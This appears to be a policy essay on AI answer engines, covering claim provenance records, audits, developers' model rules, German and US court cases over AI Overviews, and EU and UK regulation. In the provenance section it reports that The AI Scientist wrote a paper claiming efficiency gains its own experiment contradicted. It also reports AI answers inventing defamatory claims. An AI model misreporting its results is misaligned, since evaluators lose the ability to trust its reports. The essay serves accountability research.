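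This is a strong reply to the claim that AI can only recycle what people already know, but a weaker one to the worry about publishers, because people ask synthesis systems about many things that no calculation can reveal. Examples include what a council decided about a bypass, whether a landlord returns deposits and how it feels to take a new drug. A system can't retrieve this information until somebody writes it down.

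AI can also make this knowledge cheaper to produce. A reporter who once had time to read the minutes of one council can use AI to search those of fifty, and a small newspaper can use it to translate its stories. But AI reduces the visits that fund this work. A newspaper that saves 10% of its costs but loses 20% of its income is still worse off, while a university department benefits from the lower costs if its funding continues despite the lost visits.

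The model has only one stock of knowledge, so it can't show this difference. The commons could grow overall, with far more mathematics and biology in it, and still lose much of its local news. The added mathematics and biology would not replace that news for someone who wants to know, for example, whether a bypass will go past their house.

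## Design standards, audits and developers' own rules

Companies could address unsupported claims, hidden disagreement and steering without waiting for a new law. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this but have tested few of them. Redesigning a chatbot will not, however, pay for local reporting, such as finding out what a council decided about a bypass.

### A record for every claim

A citation usually points to a whole page, without showing which passage to read or whether another page disagreed. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that deep research agents should tie each key claim to specific evidence. One of their examples is The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. In one case it tried to reduce the computation needed to train a model. Its method needed 23% more computation and took 18% longer, but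 its paper still claimed better efficiency, mainly because accuracy had risen. Independent evaluators spent hours going through code and logs to work out what had happened.

Under the proposal, an agent would save a graph that connects sources to inferences and inferences to claims. Each connection has a label, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and supporting connections also get a strength from 0 to 1. The record for one claim about cooked rice might look like this:

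| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Cooked rice keeps for four days in the fridge if you cool it within an hour |
| Place in the answer | Second sentence |
| Source 1 | First country's food agency, with web address, retrieval date and the passages on storage and cooling |
| Connection | Supports, strength 0.95 |
| Source 2 | Second country's food agency, with the passage "eat within one day" |
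| Connection | Contradicts |
| Inference | The named model combined two passages from source 1 |
| Treatment of the conflict | The third sentence gives the second agency's limit |

A reader who clicked on the claim would see both agencies' advice, including the condition about cooling.

Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures of how well a system does this. Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source. Provenance soundness is the share of citations that support their claims, and contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the answer reports. Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

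The second measure, provenance soundness, needs work. The invented rice answer, with eight claims and ten citations, had a citation precision of 70%, but its provenance soundness would be only 50%. The formula scores each citation alone, so unless the threshold is lenient, the two pages that each supported half of one claim both fail. A good measure shouldn't penalise a synthesis system for combining sources, because that is its purpose.

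Contradiction transparency has a different problem, because scoring it requires a complete list of the conflicts. If the software that writes the answer also compiles the list, a conflict it overlooks won't lower its score. The record also covers only what the search fetched, so an agent that read four small migraine trials and missed the large ones could produce a flawless record and still give a misleading answer.

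There is little evidence that such records would help. The paper's example is a constructed comparison in which the proposed design scores perfectly. Rasheed and colleagues respond to the objection that the graphs would cost too much by saying that graph-based memory has made some AI agents cheaper and more successful. But those agents used graphs to carry out tasks, so the result doesn't show how much documenting every claim would cost. A sensible first test would be to time experts checking the same report with and without the records.

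A record could also note a source's financial stake in the subject. In the audit Zhou and colleagues propose, a case stays unresolved if any of the four questions lacks an answer, so an auditor can't treat a lack of evidence about a reviewer's sponsors as proof of independence.

Most readers would probably never open these records, but journalists and auditors would, and they could find in minutes what The AI Scientist's evaluators took hours to find.

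### Putting the disagreement where people will see it

In *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) watched 21 specialists each compare Google with Perplexity, Copilot or YouChat. Participants first asked questions in their own field, then debate questions that either matched or opposed their views. All 21 complained that the answer engines' responses lacked detail and that citations misrepresented their sources, and 19 said that answers to debate questions left out other viewpoints. The study's lead researcher later ran the DeepTRACE tests.

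The researchers turned these complaints into 16 recommendations.

| Part of the system | Recommendations | Main harm addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer text | Balance answers to leading questions; give specific figures; cut filler; explain why the system used its sources | One-sidedness and false confidence |
| Citations | Cite or remove claims that need support; check citations against the full source; cite every relevant source; list only sources the answer uses | Unsupported claims |
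| Sources | Favour expert sources; drop irrelevant ones; mark text that comes from the model's training; state each source's type | Weak or unidentified sources |
| Interface | Let users comment on or change sources; show source details when the cursor is over a citation; show exactly which text a citation supports; decline to answer when information is lacking | Loss of control and forced answers |

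The study shows what bothered its participants, mostly doctoral students and researchers using the systems of October 2024. It didn't test whether a redesigned engine would make users better informed.

Its data on clicks suggest that some of the recommendations won't be enough. Participants opened an average of 3.8 sources per search with Google, but only about one with an answer engine. On debate questions that matched their views, where a one-sided answer was most likely to please them, they opened 0.48 sources, compared with 1.72 on questions that opposed their views.

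Copilot already showed source details when users hovered over a citation, and participants liked this. But they opened an average of only 0.76 sources with Copilot, fewer than with Perplexity or YouChat. With seven people per engine, the difference may be due to chance, and some participants may have learned enough from the pop-up. Still, the result doesn't suggest that the feature made people read more sources.

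Adding links has rarely led users to check sources in other studies either, including Melumad's experiment with live links beside a chatbot's answers. So if two food agencies disagree, the disagreement has to appear in the answer itself. Instructing a model to be balanced may not achieve this, since in the ConflictScore tests it barely changed the share of claims that other sources contradicted. A separate check of the draft against each source would be more promising, though slower.

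Marchal and colleagues suggest visual markers that distinguish, for example, a claim based on scientific consensus from one based on blogs. In Li and Aral's experiment, orange highlights lowered trust, so people do respond to such markers. That response is sensible only if the markers are accurate, which the experiment didn't test. Badly calibrated markers could make people rely too heavily on a system, as the mere presence of an explanation did in research that Marchal and colleagues cite.

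### Google's framework and who would check it

Marchal and colleagues also set out what an AI system would need to deserve trust. In each field where people rely on it, it should reach a level of competence agreed before wide release. Tests should cover how it handles change as well as what it knows. A system that learns there is a new pope, for example, should also update its account of the Church's views.

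The system's claims should be falsifiable, meaning that people can find out if they are wrong. On request, the system should explain how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would change its conclusion. It should also behave as a conscientious person would, by being truthful, admitting the limits of its knowledge and revising its conclusions when the evidence changes. The paper calls this epistemically virtuous behaviour.

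The other two proposals are for measures outside the AI system. Provenance infrastructure would include signed digital credentials that identify an AI system, its developer and its version, along with logs of the queries and responses that systems exchange. Libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of foundational scientific, historical and cultural material that people have vetted.

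Outsiders could verify some of this much more easily than the rest.

| Requirement | Who could verify it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Outside experts with unpublished questions | A new model makes the results out of date |
| Falsifiability | Outsiders for the evidence; researchers with access to the model for the reasoning | A model may invent its stated reasons afterwards |
| Virtuous behaviour | Researchers who vary the wording and put pressure on the system | Good behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use |
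| Provenance infrastructure | Anyone who can check a digital signature | A signature doesn't show that a claim is true, and tracking authorship threatens privacy |
| Knowledge sanctuaries | The institutions that maintain them | Outsiders may not see whether an answer used them |

Google, which employs the researchers, has a stake in the standards its products must meet. A developer that helps write those standards can favour tests it already passes or requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. It can also shift work to users. The paper sensibly recommends teaching people to question AI answers, but this costs Google less than fixing the answers.

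The paper partly guards against this. It proposes that the public help decide what level of error is acceptable in fields such as medicine and law, and it suggests public logs of major model updates and retractions of false outputs. A company could start such a log now, and it would help auditors distinguish a routine update from deliberate steering.

No standard removes the commercial conflict between supporting users' reasoning and offering what they prefer. Marchal and colleagues imagine a user with a set of notes. One system offers to turn them into a finished essay, while another asks what the user thinks of the structure. The second may do more for the user's reasoning, but many people would prefer the first. The researchers acknowledge this tension. They also acknowledge that a loss of skill may take years to appear and that there is no settled way to measure a society's epistemic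 health. A company could therefore meet every short-term target without anyone knowing whether it had met the long-term aim.

Knowledge sanctuaries would give systems a reliable alternative to the AI-written pages they now cite. They would suit subjects such as chemistry and ancient history better than recent local news. Whoever decided what to admit would have a lot of authority, which is a reason to have several sanctuaries under separate control.

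### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave in its Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganised them around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

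*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a model may raise facts or consequences a user has overlooked and help them reflect, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. By this standard, if a user asks why bottled water should be banned, a chatbot should tell them that there are arguments against a ban and let them reach their own conclusion.

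An early 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec barred models from steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting key perspectives, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

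Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses many of the same issues. Anthropic asks Claude to be truthful, to express as much confidence as the evidence warrants, to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action. It is easier to test whether a model follows a rule, such as one against omitting key perspectives, than whether it has a virtue, though virtues may guide it better in situations that no rule covers.

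Published rules help only if somebody checks whether the models follow them. OpenAI has run its own tests, but a company that writes the rules, trains the model and marks the results has an incentive to mark generously. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its current models don't yet fully meet the updated Spec, and that the company is exploring new training methods.

The DeepTRACE tests offer indirect evidence about whether models give balanced answers. In August 2025, months after OpenAI introduced its rule against selective framing, more than half of GPT-5's deep research reports on debate questions gave only one side. These reports may not have broken the rule, because the questions asked for one side and OpenAI also wants its models to do what users intend. A fair compliance test would add neutral versions of the same questions, where leaving out a well-supported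 position would be much harder to excuse. Testers would also have to decide in advance which positions count as well supported, and OpenAI shouldn't make that decision alone.

### Audits that don't stop

Outside auditors need a standard that the developers didn't write. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the EBU and BBC study, provides one for news. Its criteria are whether an answer is accurate, gives enough context, separates opinion from fact and identifies its sources, and it describes 38 kinds of failure. In one example, Perplexity found nothing in a Georgian broadcaster's coverage about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't. The broadcasters have a stake in the results, but anyone can apply the list and see whether they reach the same judgments.

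A single audit goes out of date when the company changes its model, so a useful audit would run continuously. Auditors would repeat some questions each month to measure change and add new, confidential ones so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. They would also save every answer as a baseline in case they later suspected steering.

Checking claims is the main cost of an audit. If auditors ask each of four systems 1,000 questions a month and each answer contains 13 claims, they have 52,000 claims to check. At three minutes each, that takes 2,600 hours, or about 16 people working full-time. If software checks all the claims and people recheck a random 2%, the human work falls to 52 hours. People are still needed because Oumi's claim-checking model was noticeably stricter than human reviewers on the health answers. Checking whether the claims are true, as well as supported,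 would require experts and cost far more.

Some evidence suggests that outside scrutiny leads to improvements. Google, for example, removed some health overviews after the *Guardian*'s investigation. The error rate the BBC measured also fell between its two rounds, but newer models, rather than pressure from the audit, could explain the drop. So far, scrutiny has done more to get particular mistakes fixed than to show that whole systems have improved.

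Auditors could learn more if the companies helped them. For example, Xiao and colleagues' correction for biased search order requires the companies' search logs, and GDI had to infer some of Claude's sources. A basic research service would allow automated queries, identify the model version, list every page the system fetched (including those it didn't use) and give notice of changes.

Giving researchers access needn't expose anyone's private conversations, because researchers could submit their own questions. Studying personalised answers would require volunteers or carefully protected records. Companies may reasonably worry that spammers would exploit details of how their systems select pages, which is a reason to vet researchers and keep some data confidential. But if a company does the vetting, it can turn away its critics. An independent body would be a better choice, though a company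 that joined voluntarily could still leave after a bad result.

### Public and plural alternatives

A more ambitious remedy is to build systems that no single company controls. Li and colleagues propose one for education, based on "open cognitive graphs". These maps of a subject show which concepts a student needs first, which misconceptions are common, and which intermediate ideas help. Each entry records who contributed it, the evidence for it, and when someone last checked it. A language model would still write the explanations, but the graph would constrain what it taught and in what order.

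The graph has a "trunk" of widely accepted material and "branches" where communities can adapt it or keep a minority approach. In the paper's example, students struggle to move from seeing energy as a property of objects to seeing it as something a system conserves. Science teachers propose adding two steps in between, on energy transfer and system boundaries. Software checks the change for contradictions, researchers review it, and a small group of students tries it. The teachers then adopt it in their branch, and an academic committee later approves it for the trunk, which changes what every student sees.

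Rasheed and colleagues would have software document its choices as it writes, so that people can check them. Li and colleagues would reverse the order used in a claim record by having people make the main choices before anyone asks a question. That gives teachers real control, but it suits only subjects that change slowly and that someone has already mapped, so it would do little for a tenant with a lodger and a late payment in March.

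The teachers' story is also imaginary, so it illustrates the process without showing that it works. Li and colleagues acknowledge that community governance is slower than a company's decisions, that some disagreements won't be resolved, and that politics can distort technical judgement. They suggest limiting the expense by starting with a small graph of core concepts and common misconceptions. In their example, a non-profit foundation holds the model as a public trust, under a charter that forbids commercialising it. That would remove the pressure to sell advertisements, but the foundation would still need money for computing and staff every year. Wikipedia shows that a non-profit can raise such money for a reference work, though its readership is falling.

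A cheaper way to get plurality is to compare existing systems. Suppose two chatbots each get 100 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions wrong, and 50 of these are the same questions. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those shared questions, as Kim and colleagues' models did on average, they will agree on 30 wrong answers and disagree on 120 questions. A user who checked all 120 could catch 70 of the first chatbot's 100 mistakes. Running both chatbots doubles the computing cost, and the user still has to find the right answer, but a product that displayed the disagreements would at least show which questions to check.

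A publicly run system would add most to such a comparison if it used its own index and sources, because a public body that licenses a company's model inherits that model's mistakes. The system would also need protection from interference by the government that funds it. An independent board, published instructions and open records of changes would make interference easier to spot. People should also remain free to use other systems.

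## Liability, competition law and regulation

A company can withdraw from a voluntary audit or rewrite the rules it publishes for its models. Courts and regulators can force it to act, but only if somebody has a legal claim or a statute gives a regulator the power. So far they have mostly acted on behalf of people and firms defamed by AI answers, and publishers that have lost visits.

### The Munich ruling

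In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for Verlagshaus24, a German publisher's online shop. The resulting search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". According to the overview, the publisher was known for dubious business practices, trapped customers in subscriptions and often changed its name. The overview also linked the publisher to unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

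The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so their lawyers used its online form. A search eight days later still produced much the same text. On 28 May a regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that under German law, a search engine that lists other people's pages is liable only after someone has told it about an obvious violation, whereas a company is directly liable for its own statements. The court decided that the overviews were Google's own statements. They answered the question in their own words, arranged the material under their own headings and included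 advice on what to do. Above all, they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.

German law treats search engines leniently because they can't investigate every page they list and because people could hardly use the web without them. The court also found that neither reason applies to AI Overviews, since Google can compare an overview with its sources and people can search without one. It added that leniency would have left the publishers without an adequate remedy. They couldn't have sued the linked websites, which had never made the false claims, and Google would have had to remove only obvious violations.

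Google said users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that the overviews read as complete answers and gave no sign of being unreliable. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Pew's browsing data support the court on this point, since very few people clicked on the cited sources.

The judges left open whether a company is liable before anyone has reported a mistake, because these publishers had already reported the mistakes. Google called the errors "specific and narrow" and said in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims*). The injunction is interim relief, which in Germany can't be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. That court may still settle the question, because a higher regional court in Hamm imposed a similar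 duty under unfair competition law and allowed an appeal.

### A Berlin court disagrees

Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) took nearly the opposite view of the same product. It rejected a perfume company's claim over AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its trademarked perfumes. The court called the feature merely a new format for search results and held that a reasonably attentive user can tell from the links that the AI is summarising other people's pages.

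The two decisions conflict less than they appear to. Under trademark law, the question is whether Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication, which is narrower than whether it made a statement. The facts also differed, because the Berlin answers summarised pages that actually compared the perfumes. The German law firm SKW Schwarz treats the decisions together as early guidance on when courts will attribute an AI answer to its provider.

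The Berlin court's reasoning about control was less convincing. It found that Google had no influence over the choice of sources, partly because nothing suggested that Google favoured advertisers. But Google designs the software that ranks the pages and selects the passages, so it can influence an answer without favouring advertisers.

If courts follow both decisions, a company will be safest when its answers stay close to their sources. That would discourage unsupported claims, but not a faithful summary of a bad page, such as the one about the hot-dog champion.

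### American suits and platform immunity

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information somebody else provided. The protection doesn't extend to anyone who helped create or develop the information. Whether it covers AI answers therefore depends on whether the system created the statement or only passed it on.

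Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. Baughman takes the same position in *Defamation by chatbot*, but represents a man who is suing Google. In *Bouck*, as described in Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), a court let a case proceed on the theory that a social media platform's generative AI tools can make the platform a "creator" of unlawful content. The ruling came at an early stage and doesn't bind other courts. The case against immunity seems strongest where the system has invented something, as when Grokipedia combined two men named Bill Adair. An answer that quotes a defamatory web page word for word is closer to what Section 230 was meant to protect.

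Even without immunity, claimants face other obstacles. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes the suit by Mark Walters, a radio host, against OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without deciding whether Section 230 applied. The journalist hadn't believed the answer, ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors, and Walters couldn't show that OpenAI was at fault or that the answer had caused any loss.

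Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has better evidence of loss. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that the state's attorney general had sued the firm. No government had ever sued it. The company filed its claim against Google in March 2025, and the parties then disputed whether the case belonged in state or federal court.

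A third claimant, the activist Robby Starbuck, says that Google's AI systems falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court judge refused on 24 July to dismiss the case. The suit can therefore continue, but the ruling doesn't establish that Google is liable. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge left the new legal questions about AI undecided. One concerns Starbuck's allegation that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model. He says he learned this from the chatbot, which is poor evidence because a chatbot can generate a false account of its own design.

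American claimants usually want compensation and have to prove fault, which is difficult when no person wrote the disputed sentence. The Munich publishers wanted Google to stop, and German law doesn't require fault for that. The two approaches also give companies different incentives. Warnings about errors helped OpenAI in Georgia, so an American company may reduce its risk by adding a disclaimer without making its answers more accurate. Users' general awareness that AI makes mistakes didn't help Google in Munich.

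### Wrong answers that defame nobody

Defamation law covers false statements that harm the reputation of a person or company, so it doesn't apply when an AI overview invents a storage time for cooked rice. A reader who falls ill might sue on other grounds, but European precedent is discouraging. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

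New EU product liability rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and count software, including AI systems, as a product. They still exclude information as such. Courts will have to decide whether a dangerous answer results from defective software or is merely bad information, like the newspaper column.

Liability for omissions is even harder to establish. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the publishers lost on one statement because the court thought readers could, at most, infer it. German courts ban an implied claim only if the text makes it unavoidable. "Seven out of ten trials found that the tablet reduces migraine" is true, and a lawyer would struggle to show that it forces readers to conclude that the tablet works. Each misled buyer has also lost only the price of a packet of tablets, too little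 to justify a lawsuit.

### Publishers' control over their pages

Competition law can address publishers' complaint that Google can set the terms on which it uses their pages in AI answers. Google has this power because publishers need to appear in its search results. Radsch (2026) argues in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that no other AI company has this power over them.

In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised search. In his September 2025 decision on remedies, he declined to require an opt-out that would let publishers keep their pages out of Google's AI products, because the court had heard "no testimony from a single publisher" and there could be "no cure without evidence". He did require Google to share some search index and user data with qualified rivals. This could reduce concentration in search indexing, because rivals would have less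 need to build an index from nothing.

Radsch says that Agarwal and Sen's experiment on clicks now provides the missing evidence, which came too late for that case but could be used in others. Radsch directs a centre at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate monopolies, but the experiment is independent and shows that overviews reduce visits to websites. The experiment alone doesn't show that Google broke competition law. An authority would also have to establish that Google used its market power to impose unfair terms, and that a remedy would help.

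Four other authorities were examining Google's AI search in November 2026.

- **European Commission.** The Independent Publishers Alliance complained to it in June 2025, and in December 2025 it opened a formal investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. PPC Land reported in the summer of 2026 that it was also preparing a record fine under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the conduct of the largest platforms. The concerns behind the fine included Google's favouring of its own services through AI Overviews.
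- **UK Competition and Markets Authority.** In October 2025 it gave Google's search business "strategic market status", which allows it to impose rules of conduct. The status covers AI Overviews and AI Mode. In January 2026 it proposed that publishers should be able to keep their content out of these features while remaining in ordinary search.
- **Brazil's CADE.** Its investigation concerns payment to publishers.
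- **India's competition authority.** Radsch lists it among those considering the effect on publishers.

An opt-out does little for a publisher acting alone. Suppose ten websites explain how long rice keeps. If one leaves, Google can write much the same overview from the other nine, and the website that left loses both its link and its visits. All ten might do better if they left together, but each has a reason to stay while the others do. Radsch makes a similar point and considers individual opt-outs an inadequate remedy.

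Opt-outs could also make answers worse for readers. Publishers with paid reporters have the most to protect and may opt out first, while sites full of AI-written text have good reason to stay in. Requiring Google to pay for the content it uses would avoid this problem and help to fund reporting. But somebody would have to set the price, and a payment for each citation would reward pages written to attract citations.

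Even a perfect competition remedy wouldn't ensure that answers are accurate or balanced. Competing companies can share blind spots, and users may prefer whichever system agrees with them.

### Systemic risks under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to addressing the collective effects of AI answers. It places special duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large. At least once a year, they must assess "systemic risks", including harm to elections, public debate, public health and fundamental rights, and they must take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to relevant data, which Google and OpenAI otherwise provide only voluntarily.

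AI Overviews are part of Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023. The ODI considers individual chatbot conversations largely outside the Act's scope. But ChatGPT can also search the web, and by OpenAI's count its search function had passed the user threshold by the autumn of 2025. The duties apply only once the Commission designates the service.

The duties cover risks to society, so a company doesn't have to correct any particular slanted answer. One-sided answers about a candidate in the week before an election might count as such a risk if enough people saw them, but ones about bottled water probably wouldn't. Each company also makes the first assessment of its own service. If ChatGPT and Google gave the same wrong account of a vaccine, OpenAI and Google could each regard their own contribution as modest, and neither would have to look for errors that their services share.

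### Transparency rules in the AI Act

A set of transparency rules in the EU's AI Act applies from 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market more time to add these marks. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

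The disclosure rule could help readers identify AI-written pages among the sources of AI answers, though the exception for human review will cover many of those pages. The other rules add little for readers of AI Overviews, which already carry a label, and labelling a summary as AI-written doesn't show which trials it left out.

A separate rule, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. It might apply if a system's owner secretly steered its answers about a medicine. It is unlikely to apply to a slight preference for one side of a political argument, because nobody could show significant harm to anyone in particular.

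The Munich judges found that the Act gave the publishers no claim of their own. It only let them complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to any remedies they already had under other laws.

### Ofcom and generative search

Ofcom's paper of November 2025 described the risks of answer engines, but the regulator has few powers over most of them. Its main tool is the Online Safety Act. The ODI's view that answer engines fall outside the Act is too broad, because Ofcom had already told companies in November 2024 that an AI tool which searches more than one website or database counts as a search service.

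The ODI is right on the more important point, that the Act concerns illegal content and physical or psychological harm. A search service has to reduce the risk that people encounter terrorist material or that children see pages encouraging self-harm. It has no duty to mention the large trials that found no benefit from a tablet. British data protection law doesn't cover such omissions either, because its rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on someone.

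### What the law covers

| Harm | Main legal tool | Who can use it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement about a person or company | Defamation and personality law | The person or company | Proof of fault and platform immunity in the US |
| Lost visits and unpaid use of content | Competition law | Competition authorities, often after a complaint | Doesn't concern accuracy |
| Injury from wrong advice | Product liability or negligence | The injured person | Information alone isn't a product under EU rules |
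| Undisclosed AI authorship | AI Act | National authorities | A label doesn't show what is missing |
| Secret steering by an owner | AI Act's ban on manipulation; Digital Services Act | National authorities and the European Commission | Hard to prove without the company's records |
| One-sidedness and omission | Digital Services Act | European Commission | Most subjects and all individual answers |
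| The same error in several systems | None aimed at it | Nobody | Companies assess their services separately |

Most legal and regulatory action so far falls in the first two rows. A solar company can count its cancelled contracts and a newspaper its lost visits, so each has a reason to complain and evidence to support the complaint. A reader who never learned about the three large migraine trials doesn't know that anything went wrong. Millions of such readers may together lose far more than one publisher does, but no single reader has a claim worth bringing.

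### Whether the state should require balance

The case for filling this gap is that the few companies that supply most of the answers lack accountability. Voters can't remove their executives, and users seldom notice an omission, so neither elections nor competition puts much pressure on them. Many democracies accept that broadcasters with far smaller audiences should meet standards of fairness.

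The ODI proposes adapting Ofcom's "due impartiality" rule, which requires British broadcasters to cover a sufficient range of views, though they need not give each the same weight. The duty would apply only to high-risk subjects, such as elections and public health emergencies. The ODI also cites Wikipedia's neutrality policy as evidence that large institutions can apply such a standard. The policy shows that balance is workable, but volunteers adopted it and enforce it themselves, so it is weaker evidence that a government should impose one.

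The main objection is that somebody would have to decide which questions are open and which views deserve space. Governments have a stake in many of those decisions. China's rules show how far such control can go, and the US order on "woke AI" shows that an elected government can also treat its opponents' ideas as bias. Even without dictating answers, a regulator that could fine a company for unbalanced answers about immigration would give the company good reason to learn what the government considered balanced. People who trust the present government with this power may not trust a later one with it.

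A duty of balance could also make answers less useful, because the easiest way to comply may be to refuse difficult questions or answer them blandly. American broadcasters were subject to a "fairness doctrine" from 1949 until 1987, when the federal regulator abandoned it, partly because it believed the doctrine led stations to avoid controversial subjects. A badly drafted duty could also encourage false balance, such as a chatbot presenting the chemtrails conspiracy theory as a serious position to avoid a complaint.

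A duty of balance would probably be unconstitutional in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the government may not interfere with private speech to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. It is less certain that an AI answer counts as the company's speech. The Munich court gave Google's free-speech interest less weight because the claims came from an algorithm and didn't express anyone's conviction. This reasoning is plausible, but it leaves out people's interest in receiving information and opinions without state interference, whoever or whatever wrote them.

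These objections rule out a general duty of balance, but they are much weaker against duties to test and disclose. A law could require the largest services to ask their systems the same questions with opposite slants, publish how often the answers left out one side, and keep a public record of changes to models and hidden instructions. It could also guarantee researchers access. Companies would face penalties for concealing or falsifying this information, but not for the views expressed in their systems' answers. As a step in this direction, the ODI suggests risk assessments that cover sycophancy and are checked by independent auditors.

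Choosing the test questions would still involve judgement, so it would be better if several independent bodies each published their own set. Even if a company reported bad results and changed nothing, journalists, competitors and large customers such as schools and hospitals would have evidence they now lack, and a company that secretly slanted its answers would be more likely to be caught.
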